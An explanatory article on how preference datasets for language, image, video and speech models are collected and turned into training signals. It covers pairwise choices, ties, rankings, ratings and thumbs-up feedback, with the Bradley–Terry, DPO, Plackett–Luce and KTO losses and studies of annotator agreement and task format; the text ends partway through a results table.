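# Preference datasets and task formats for aligning language, speech and vision generative models

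## What is a preference dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

A preference dataset records which of a model's outputs people prefer. Developers use it late in building a generative model, which is a model that produces text, images, video or sound. The model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns the patterns in a very large body of existing material. After pretraining, it can produce both good and bad work, and training on preference data makes it more likely to produce the work people would choose. The model's input is called a prompt, each output is called a response, whether it is a paragraph, a picture or a recording, and the people who judge responses are called annotators.

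### Three records

The 40,476 records in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) are typical of preference data for text. Each contains a conversation up to the user's latest message, answers from two different models, and ratings from three to five annotators. Each annotator picks a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. The final rating can still be a tie, because the team averages the three ratings that agree most and rounds the result, so that −1, 1 and 1 become 0.

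An image record is simpler. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected its records through a web application in which a user types a description, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. Each record stores the description, both pictures, the user's answer and an anonymous user identifier. Researchers can use the identifier to study individual taste. For example, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate preferences for the 631 users with the most recorded pairs.

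In speech, the prompt is a sentence to read aloud, usually with a short recording of the voice to imitate. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 99,000 pairs of synthetic recordings made from such prompts. Annotators first marked whether each recording had missing, added or mispronounced words, then judged on a five-step scale which one sounded more natural.

Most of this detail is removed before training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one notation for a preference pair in every modality: (*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*, *y<sub>l</sub>*), where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the chosen response (the winner) and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one (the loser). Converting annotations into such pairs takes decisions that a reader of the finished dataset may never notice. Zhang and colleagues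 discarded pairs on which three annotators gave three different verdicts, took a majority vote on the rest and then dropped the ties. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked how strong each preference was, discarded the weakest and treated all the others as equal.

### Why people compare outputs

Some tasks, such as arithmetic and coding, need no annotators because a program can check the answer or run the code against tests. But a program cannot check whether a story has a good plot, an example from Wang and colleagues, and there is no single correct story to compare it with.

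Researchers have tried to measure such qualities automatically. For summaries, they long used ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people judged machine-written summaries selected by a model trained on human preferences to be better than those selected by ROUGE. For images, the usual metric is Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how closely a batch of generated images resembles a batch of real ones but does not use the prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine image models by this metric, the result was nearly the reverse of the human judges' ranking, with a correlation of −0.900 between the two.

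Automatic metrics can also be poor guides to which speech listeners prefer or find natural. Word error rate counts the mistakes in an automatic transcript of a clip, but a flat, robotic voice can be easy to transcribe. On 1,000 pairs where the annotators all agreed, Zhang and colleagues found that the clip with the lower error rate was the more natural one only 57.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer automatic naturalness scores, and none predicted which voices listeners would rather talk to. On two of the three, higher scores tended to go to voices that listeners found less human.

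Researchers ask people for comparisons partly because people are inconsistent when they score items one at a time. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, attribute this to drifting standards, with annotators scoring each item against earlier ones rather than a fixed idea of what a 4 out of 5 is. Showing two responses together gives every annotator the same point of reference. Annotators can also compare attempts at a task they could not do themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to demonstrate through a robot's joints but easy to recognize.

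### From prompts to a tuned model

Building a preference dataset begins with choosing prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions. The team removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. For the first version, the team had to ask its annotators to write prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that could not yet follow them.

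Next, one or more models produce responses. Responses from the model being tuned are called on-policy data. Some projects use a wider range of sources. Wang and colleagues used 17 language models, and *HPSv3* (2025) describes an image dataset that includes real photographs alongside generated images and pairs each image for a prompt with every other image for that prompt.

People then judge the responses. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and gave them detailed instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model (described below) overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

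Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, took a looser approach, letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and hoping that variety would make up for the lack of checking. Kirstain and colleagues went further and used no hired judges for their dataset. They had a good argument for this. When outsiders who did not know what the original user had in mind guessed which picture that user had picked, they scored 68.0% on a measure that gives random guessing 56.8%.

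After training, researchers test the model on prompts that were not in its training data. Because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the untuned GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The team also checked whether the model had learned only the preferences of its own contractors. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all the annotators were hired through the same channels.

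Many projects then go round again with responses from the improved model. Bai and colleagues did so roughly every week.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

A choice between two responses has to become a number before a model can learn from it. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) and that only the gap between two scores matters:

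$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. If the two scores are equal, it is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings convert the gap between two players into an expected result in the same way.

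A reward model estimates these scores. Developers commonly take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts words and put in one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model to make this loss small, on average, over all preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training shifts the scores much more in the second case, so one wrong label can have a large effect on a model that had ranked the pair correctly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%. They also kept ties, counting each as half a win for either side, so that the loss on a tie is smallest when the two scores are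 equal.

Bai and colleagues checked whether their crowdworkers' choices followed the curve, given the score gaps between responses. The fit was very good for a reward model trained only on helpfulness and slightly worse for one that also covered harmful requests.

The reward model can now stand in for the annotators. The generative model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal has two parts:

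$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub>, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before this stage. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two differ, and β controls how strongly training penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce odd responses unlike any the annotators saw, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

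### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is not strictly necessary. For any set of scores, the goal above has an exact best solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this equation gives the score in terms of the best model π\*:

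$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor, and nobody can practically compute it, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry formula and gives the DPO loss. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, *g*(*y*), for the change in a response's log probability since training began:

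$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls when the chosen response gains more log probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, and training changes these to −38 and −36. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, a difference of 3. Multiplying this by β = 0.1 gives 0.3, which implies a 57% chance that the chosen response is preferred and a loss of 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. With β = 1, the same shift would imply a 95% chance, and the model would have little left to learn from this pair.

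The model in this example still assigns a higher log-probability to the rejected response (−36) than to the chosen one (−38). DPO rewards change relative to the reference model, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the model would now produce the chosen response.

The formula also depends on where the responses came from. In the method's standard recipe, the reference model writes both, but the responses in a public dataset come from other people's models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the model to imitate the chosen responses, which brings its outputs closer to those in the dataset. Image generators need a further change, because most cannot readily compute the probability of a finished picture.

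Zhang and colleagues tried both routes on one small speech model. Before tuning, it read 84% of test texts accurately. DPO on their human-labeled pairs raised that to 91% and improved naturalness by 0.16 points on a comparison scale where 0 means no change. When they instead trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to score new recordings during tuning, accuracy rose to 90% and naturalness improved by 0.25 points. The margins of error (0.08 and 0.09) are too wide to tell which route worked better.

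### Measuring agreement

All of this assumes that annotators roughly agree. The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same verdict. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among their contractors, and Bai and colleagues report about 63% between their crowdworkers and the company's researchers. These figures are hard to compare because the two projects measured agreement between different kinds of people. Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two equally likely options, and a third of the time when "tie" is an equally likely third.

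Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that random labels would produce, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is used for ratings, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Researchers can calculate it for a single rater or for the average of several.

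The last distinction matters in practice because many datasets have one verdict per pair. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people rate the same answers as either text or synthetic speech. Alpha was 0.23 for text and 0.32 for speech. The intraclass correlation was about as low for a single rater, at 0.24 and 0.31, but was 0.74 and 0.81 for the average of about nine raters.

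### A short history

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep learning, using one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A few hundred to a few thousand comparisons were enough for a task. By 2019 other researchers had tried it on language models. Stiennon and colleagues followed in 2020 with larger models and 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues applied it to general assistants. Images followed within a year. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) lists three new datasets with 137,000, 584,000 and 798,000 human choices. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version of one of them, Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs. Speech came last. A March 2025 literature search by Broukhim, Shen and colleagues found only 30 papers out of about 500 that applied preference learning to audio. The gap has since narrowed with the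 99,000 pairs of *SpeechJudge* and the roughly 100,000 human-labeled pairs behind VoiceJudge, a reward model that *M5-TTS* (2026) uses in place of some listening tests. VoiceJudge is an imperfect substitute for a listener, because its output changed on 23 of 311 pairs when the order of the two clips was swapped.

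## What forms can a preference judgment take?

Annotators can pick the best response, rank responses, rate them, correct them or explain what is wrong with them. Each format records different information in the dataset and leaves some out.

| Format | What the annotator does | What the record holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two responses | Chosen and rejected response | How much better the winner is, and whether the annotator was guessing |
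| Choice with ties | Picks a response or declares a tie | Both responses and one of three verdicts | Whether tied responses are both good or both bad |
| Choice with strength | Picks a response and says how much better it is | A pair plus a step on a scale, such as "slightly" or "much" | Whether two annotators mean the same thing by "slightly" |
| Best of four | Picks the best of four responses | All four responses and the winner | The order of the three losers |
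| Full ranking | Puts three or more responses in order | The responses and their positions | The size of the gaps, and whether any response is good |
| Rating | Scores one response on a fixed scale | The response and a number | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one response | The response and a yes or no | Which of two approved responses is better |
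| Scores on several qualities | Judges each quality separately | One verdict or rating per quality | How much each quality matters |
| Marked words or image regions | Highlights the faulty parts | The position of each mark | Whether unmarked parts are good or just unchecked |
| Corrected response | Edits the response | The original and the edited version | Why the annotator made the change |
| Written reason | Explains a judgment | Free text beside the verdict | Anything the annotator did not think to mention |

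In storage, a pair, a ranking and a rating might look like this (the example is invented):

```
PAIR
  prompt:    "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall"
  chosen:    image_B
  rejected:  image_A

RANKING
  prompt:    "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall"
  images:    [image_A, image_B, image_C, image_D]
  ranks:     [2, 1, 4, 3]

RATING
  prompt:    "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall"
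  image:     image_B
  annotator: 18
  rating:    4        (scale: 1 to 5)
```

The ranking can be converted into six pairs, including the one shown above it, but no number of pairs can be converted into a rating, such as the 4 out of 5 the annotator would give image B. Even so, the most common practice is to keep only the chosen and rejected responses, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) attributes this to such pairs being easy to train on.

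### Forced choices and ties

A forced choice between two responses can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss or DPO. However, annotators must pick one even when the two are about equally good, and the resulting record looks the same as one from a strong preference. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to compare two recordings on five qualities, such as timing and emotion, and then to choose an overall winner. Listeners could declare a tie on individual qualities, and did so in 55.1% of those judgments, but they could not declare an overall tie. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) offers "same" as a third option in its evaluations, so that annotators don't have to pick a winner when the difference is subtle.

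Developers then have to decide what to do with the ties. The *SpeechJudge* team dropped them, and Christiano and colleagues counted each as half a win for either side. A third way is to replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that has three outcomes. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that annotators cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α. Writing *d* for the first response's score minus the second's, it gives:

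$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

The probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss add up to one. With α = 1.1 (about the natural logarithm of 3), two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. When the scores differ by 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. The Bradley–Terry model would predict 88% wins and 12% losses. The training loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

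The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

Here ν controls how common ties are. When ν is 1, equal responses again tie half the time, but ties decline more slowly than under Rao–Kupper as the gap grows and still make up 39% of outcomes at a gap of 2. Unlike Rao–Kupper, the Davidson model keeps the Bradley–Terry odds of one response winning rather than the other.

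Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, compared a plain Bradley–Terry reward model with a Rao–Kupper one on pairs of generated videos. The plain model gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps. The Rao–Kupper model kept the gaps for tied pairs close to zero and still separated clear winners from losers. The team set the threshold so that the model gives two equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same setting for a newer video reward model.

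*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds both tie models to the DPO loss and tests them on translation and summarization, using language models that are now old and small. Adding near-tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse. The tie-aware versions did about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference model. They stayed closer because, when people would split evenly between two responses, the ideal DPO solution keeps the relative probability of those responses the same as in the reference model.

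These results are weaker evidence for keeping ties than they may seem, because discarding them worked just as well on the task itself. The ties were also artificial. For translation, Chen and colleagues treated the two candidates with the closest automatic quality scores as tied, though no person had judged them equal.

### Strength of preference

If annotators say how much better the winner is, the reward model can learn to separate strong preferences more widely than weak ones. The usual method subtracts a margin *m* inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

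$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. With no margin, the loss is 0.13, and further training changes the scores little. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.31, and a margin of 3 raises it to 1.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. A developer who has ratings instead of strength labels can use the difference between two ratings as the margin, so a response rated 5 and one rated 2 would have a margin of 3.

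A step on the annotator's scale has no natural equivalent in reward points, so the size of the margin must be chosen with care. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which users score each answer from 1 to 100. A raw difference could be as large as 99, which would dominate the loss, so they sorted the differences into four groups by size and assigned them margins of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

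Meta introduced margins for its Llama 2 models in 2023 and found that they helped on clearly different responses but hurt on similar ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped them for Llama 3 after their benefit shrank as the team scaled up its data.

### Rankings and the pairs inside them

Ranking is an efficient way to collect many preference pairs. In HPD v2, the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2*, annotators ranked 107,515 groups of four images for the training data, with one annotator per group. Each ranking of four images gives six pairs, or 645,090 in total. For the test data, ten annotators ranked each of 400 larger groups, which adds 4,000 rankings and 153,000 pairs. The dataset's 798,090 recorded choices therefore come from 111,515 rankings.

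Ranking four images yields six pairs, but these carry less information than six separate judgments because some pairs follow from others. An annotator who puts B above A and A above D has also put B above D. Six separate choices could come out in 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways, some of them circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), but four images have only 24 possible orders. A ranking of four therefore carries at most as much information as 4.6 yes-or-no answers. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but carries at most as much information as 18.5 answers.

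One ranking mistake can also make several pairs wrong. If an annotator ranking four images overlooks a sixth finger and puts an image first when it belongs last, three of the six resulting pairs are wrong. All six also reflect one person's taste on one prompt, so they provide little evidence of whether other people would agree.

The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues overfitted when they shuffled the pairs, because each response in a ranking of *K* appears in *K* − 1 pairs, so a single pass over the data repeats it many times. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports the same problem and the same solution, processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model then scores each response only once. Averaging the loss over those pairs also stops long rankings from outweighing short ones.

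Another option is to skip the pairs and model the ranking directly. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For responses numbered from best to worst:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

If the reward model scores the responses in the invented ranking above at 2 for B, 1 for A, 0 for D and −1 for C, the probability of picking B first is 64%. A then has a 67% chance of being picked over D and C, and D has a 73% chance of being picked over C. Multiplying these gives 31% for the whole order, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With only two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

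*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically for a linear reward function. If people rank as Plackett–Luce assumes, both approaches arrive at the right scores given enough data, but modeling the whole ranking makes better use of large datasets. This result depends on the Plackett–Luce assumption, which implies that comparisons with no response in common are independent even when they come from the same ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that this is odd, because an annotator who ranked several copies of the same two items together would hardly judge each copy afresh.

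Developers can also use part of a ranking. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) adapts DPO to rankings of five responses that specify only the top places, though a reward model rather than a person does the ranking.

### The best of four

A best-of-four choice is the shortest possible cut, because it keeps only the first step of the ranking. Its probability is the first factor in the Plackett–Luce formula, as in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025):

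$$P(\text{response } k \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

More often, developers split a choice among four answers into three pairs, each matching the winner with one of the other answers. Users of the Community Alignment dataset picked the best of four answers at every turn of a conversation, and Verhoeven and colleagues got about 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns of its English data. The same turns would have given about 275,000 pairs if users had ranked all four answers, but how they would have ranked the other three is unknown.

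PRISM's scores rank every answer, unless two scores are equal. If a user gives four answers 90, 70, 65 and 20, all six pairs have a winner, and the scores also show that the second and third answers were close while the fourth was far behind. A best-of-four click on the same answers would record only that the first one won. The click provides at most 2 bits of information, compared with 4.6 for the full ranking, but the user makes one choice instead of giving four scores.

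### Ranking the comparisons themselves

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of preference strength, such as ratings and response times, without relying on their absolute values. One annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and some people click faster than others. But if a single annotator takes one second over one pair and five seconds over another, the quick choice was probably the easier one. ResponseRank therefore compares signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's judgments, and uses only their order.

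It works as follows. For each comparison, the reward model produces a score gap *s*, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The method sorts the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy item at the end with a fixed gap of zero. It then applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the comparisons instead of to the responses. For three comparisons:

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}$$

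The 1 in each denominator comes from the dummy item, since *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1. This probability is high only when stronger preferences have larger gaps and all three gaps are positive, meaning that the reward model ranks each pair as the annotator did. For a group with one comparison, only the last factor remains, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can also include pairs that have no strength signal.

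Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals on MultiPref, a text dataset with four judgments per pair. Agreement among the four annotators worked best. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry loss, and matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in strength, categories and reasons for each pair, which took up much of the recorded time.

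Agreement between annotators worked best as a signal, but it is expensive to collect because measuring it takes several judgments per pair instead of one. ResponseRank also discards ties, although a tie is one of the clearest signs of a weak preference.

### Ratings

A rating needs only one response, so annotators can judge responses as they arrive. The simplest training method is regression, in which the reward model tries to predict the rating *z* and the loss is the squared error:

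$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - z\big)^2$$

Ratings from several annotators are usually averaged first in speech research, where the result is the mean opinion score.

A model that predicts ratings well will also order most pairs correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a version of this. The model can misorder a pair only if its errors on the two ratings add up to at least the true gap between them, so the pairs at risk are those with similar ratings.

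Liu and colleagues had the same annotators compare videos and rate each one from 1 to 5, so their data can be used to test the two formats directly. The team trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, using increasing amounts of data. Both improved, but the model trained on comparisons was more accurate throughout. The team's explanation is that annotators can often see a difference between two videos that they would both rate 4.

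### Thumbs up or down

Many products ask users only whether they liked a response. The simplest way to learn from this feedback is to treat it as a yes-or-no prediction. The reward model turns its score *r* into a probability of approval, σ(*r*), and the loss is −log σ(*r*) for a thumbs up and −log(1 − σ(*r*)) for a thumbs down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same kind of loss for reward models trained to predict whether answers to math problems are correct.

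DPO cannot use these labels directly because it needs two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) removes that requirement. It takes its idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people as judging outcomes by whether they are above or below a reference point. In DPO, each response in a pair serves as the comparison for the other. KTO compares a single response with a reference point *z* instead. Using *g*(*y*) again for the change in a response's log probability since training began, the loss in its simplest form is:

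$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y) - z\,]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z - g(y)\,]\big)$$

The reference point is the average of *g* over the model's own current responses, which is the same *D*<sub>KL</sub> that measured drift from the reference model earlier. The loss falls when a liked response gains more log probability than this average, or when a disliked response gains less. Developers can weight the two kinds of label differently if one is much more common. The loss for one response cannot exceed 1, whereas the DPO loss has no upper limit, so a badly mislabeled response influences training less than it would under DPO.

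If users give a thumbs-up to two answers to the same question, the ratings don't show which they would prefer, and KTO cannot recover that preference.

### Several qualities at once

Liu and colleagues collected separate judgments of a video's visual quality, its motion quality and how well it matched the prompt, because a video can look beautiful and still ignore the prompt. Their reward model scores each of the three separately, and each score has its own loss. At first, the same video could get different visual scores depending on its prompt. They fixed this by having the model produce the visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt.

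Developers can use separate scores to see what to repair, but someone still has to decide how to combine them. In the speech data of Huo and colleagues, weighting all five qualities equally predicted the listeners' overall choice 93.0% of the time. Equal weights may not work as well elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 alongside eleven yes-or-no flags for problems such as invented facts and harmful advice, and equal weights seem unlikely to be right for those flags.

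### Marks, corrections and reasons

The remaining formats show where a response went wrong or why. In math, annotators can mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the loss for the version with two labels, which is the thumbs-up loss applied to every step and added up:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \big[\,c_i \log p_i + (1 - c_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

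Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if step *i* is correct and 0 if not, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the reward model's probability that it is correct. The same loss works for marked words. For images, Winata and colleagues treat small patches like words, so an annotator's mark on a deformed hand becomes a label on the patches it covers.

Correcting a response produces a preference pair, with the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected. Suppose a model writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and it was built for a world's fair," and the annotator changes the year to 1889. A language model's log probability for a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each predicted from the words before it. The two versions are identical up to "in", so that part cancels in the DPO loss and the training signal begins at the wrong year. In an ordinary pair, the two responses may differ in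 many ways, and the label doesn't indicate which differences mattered. Corrections are less practical for images and sound because few annotators could repair the response themselves.

Written reasons carry the most information of any format but are the hardest to use. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that people take about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference, and that written feedback worked better for training summarization systems. But the Bradley–Terry and DPO losses have no term for written reasons, so developers who collect them often use them only to check the data.

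Written reasons for a preference can be used to train a judge that gives its reasons along with its verdict. The judge learns to predict each next word, as in ordinary language modeling. Huo and colleagues did this for speech, using reasons written by a commercial model because human-written ones would have cost too much. The trained judge sometimes gave persuasive reasons for the wrong verdict.

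## Does the way of asking change what people prefer?

The task format determines what a dataset records, but it may also change which answer people prefer. Someone who sees one answer alone can only judge it against a general idea of a good answer, while someone who sees two will notice how they differ. If this leads to different preferences, converting ratings into preference pairs produces different training data from asking for comparisons.

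### Two groups, two formats

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from early 2023 that is now far out of date. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the responses in each pair and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s make a tie.

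The formats gave the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs, a mismatch of 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but in its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that also supplied labels.) The human results break down like this:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
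| **Ratings: first better** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second better** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of the mismatches, which make up 45.0% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Another 14.2% of pairs are reversals, where the two formats produced opposite winners. That is a lot, because it amounts to a third of the pairs with a winner in both formats.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred without a change of format, since people disagree even when they answer the same question. When Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting a tie against a winner as half right. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63.1%. A single worker is noisier than a panel, so agreement between two panels using the same format would probably be higher than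 62.7%. The effect of the format is the difference between that unknown figure and 63.1%.

One example suggests how the way of asking could change which response people prefer. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of rules, and both responses broke several. Workers who rated each response on its own gave the first a 4 or 5 and the second a 1 or 2. But two of the three workers who compared the responses chose the second. One of them preferred it because it turned the task into a riddle and the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

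### Does the format carry through to the model?

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Both sets of labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo because there was too little human data. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 responses, and the team kept each reward model's highest-scoring response. People then judged these against responses from an older OpenAI model.

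When the judges compared responses, Alpaca's ordinary output won 33.9% of the time. Choosing among its responses with a reward model trained on ratings raised this by 5.3 points, and choosing with one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were 5 and about 4 points respectively. The advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, but the remaining difference of a point or less is too small to show that training on ratings was better, since it is well within the margin of error for 553 prompts.

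The result could have come from the different losses used to train the two reward models, so the team converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the Bradley–Terry loss. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the model trained on comparisons still scored higher under comparisons (47.3% to 45%) and lower under ratings (42% to 46%). A developer who tests a model only in the format that produced its training labels may therefore overestimate the improvement.

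### One group, both formats

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the team behind *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found much closer agreement between formats. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and rated both on five-step scales for helpfulness and other qualities. The annotator then chose the better response and said how much better it was, with no option to declare a tie. The strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

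The team then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
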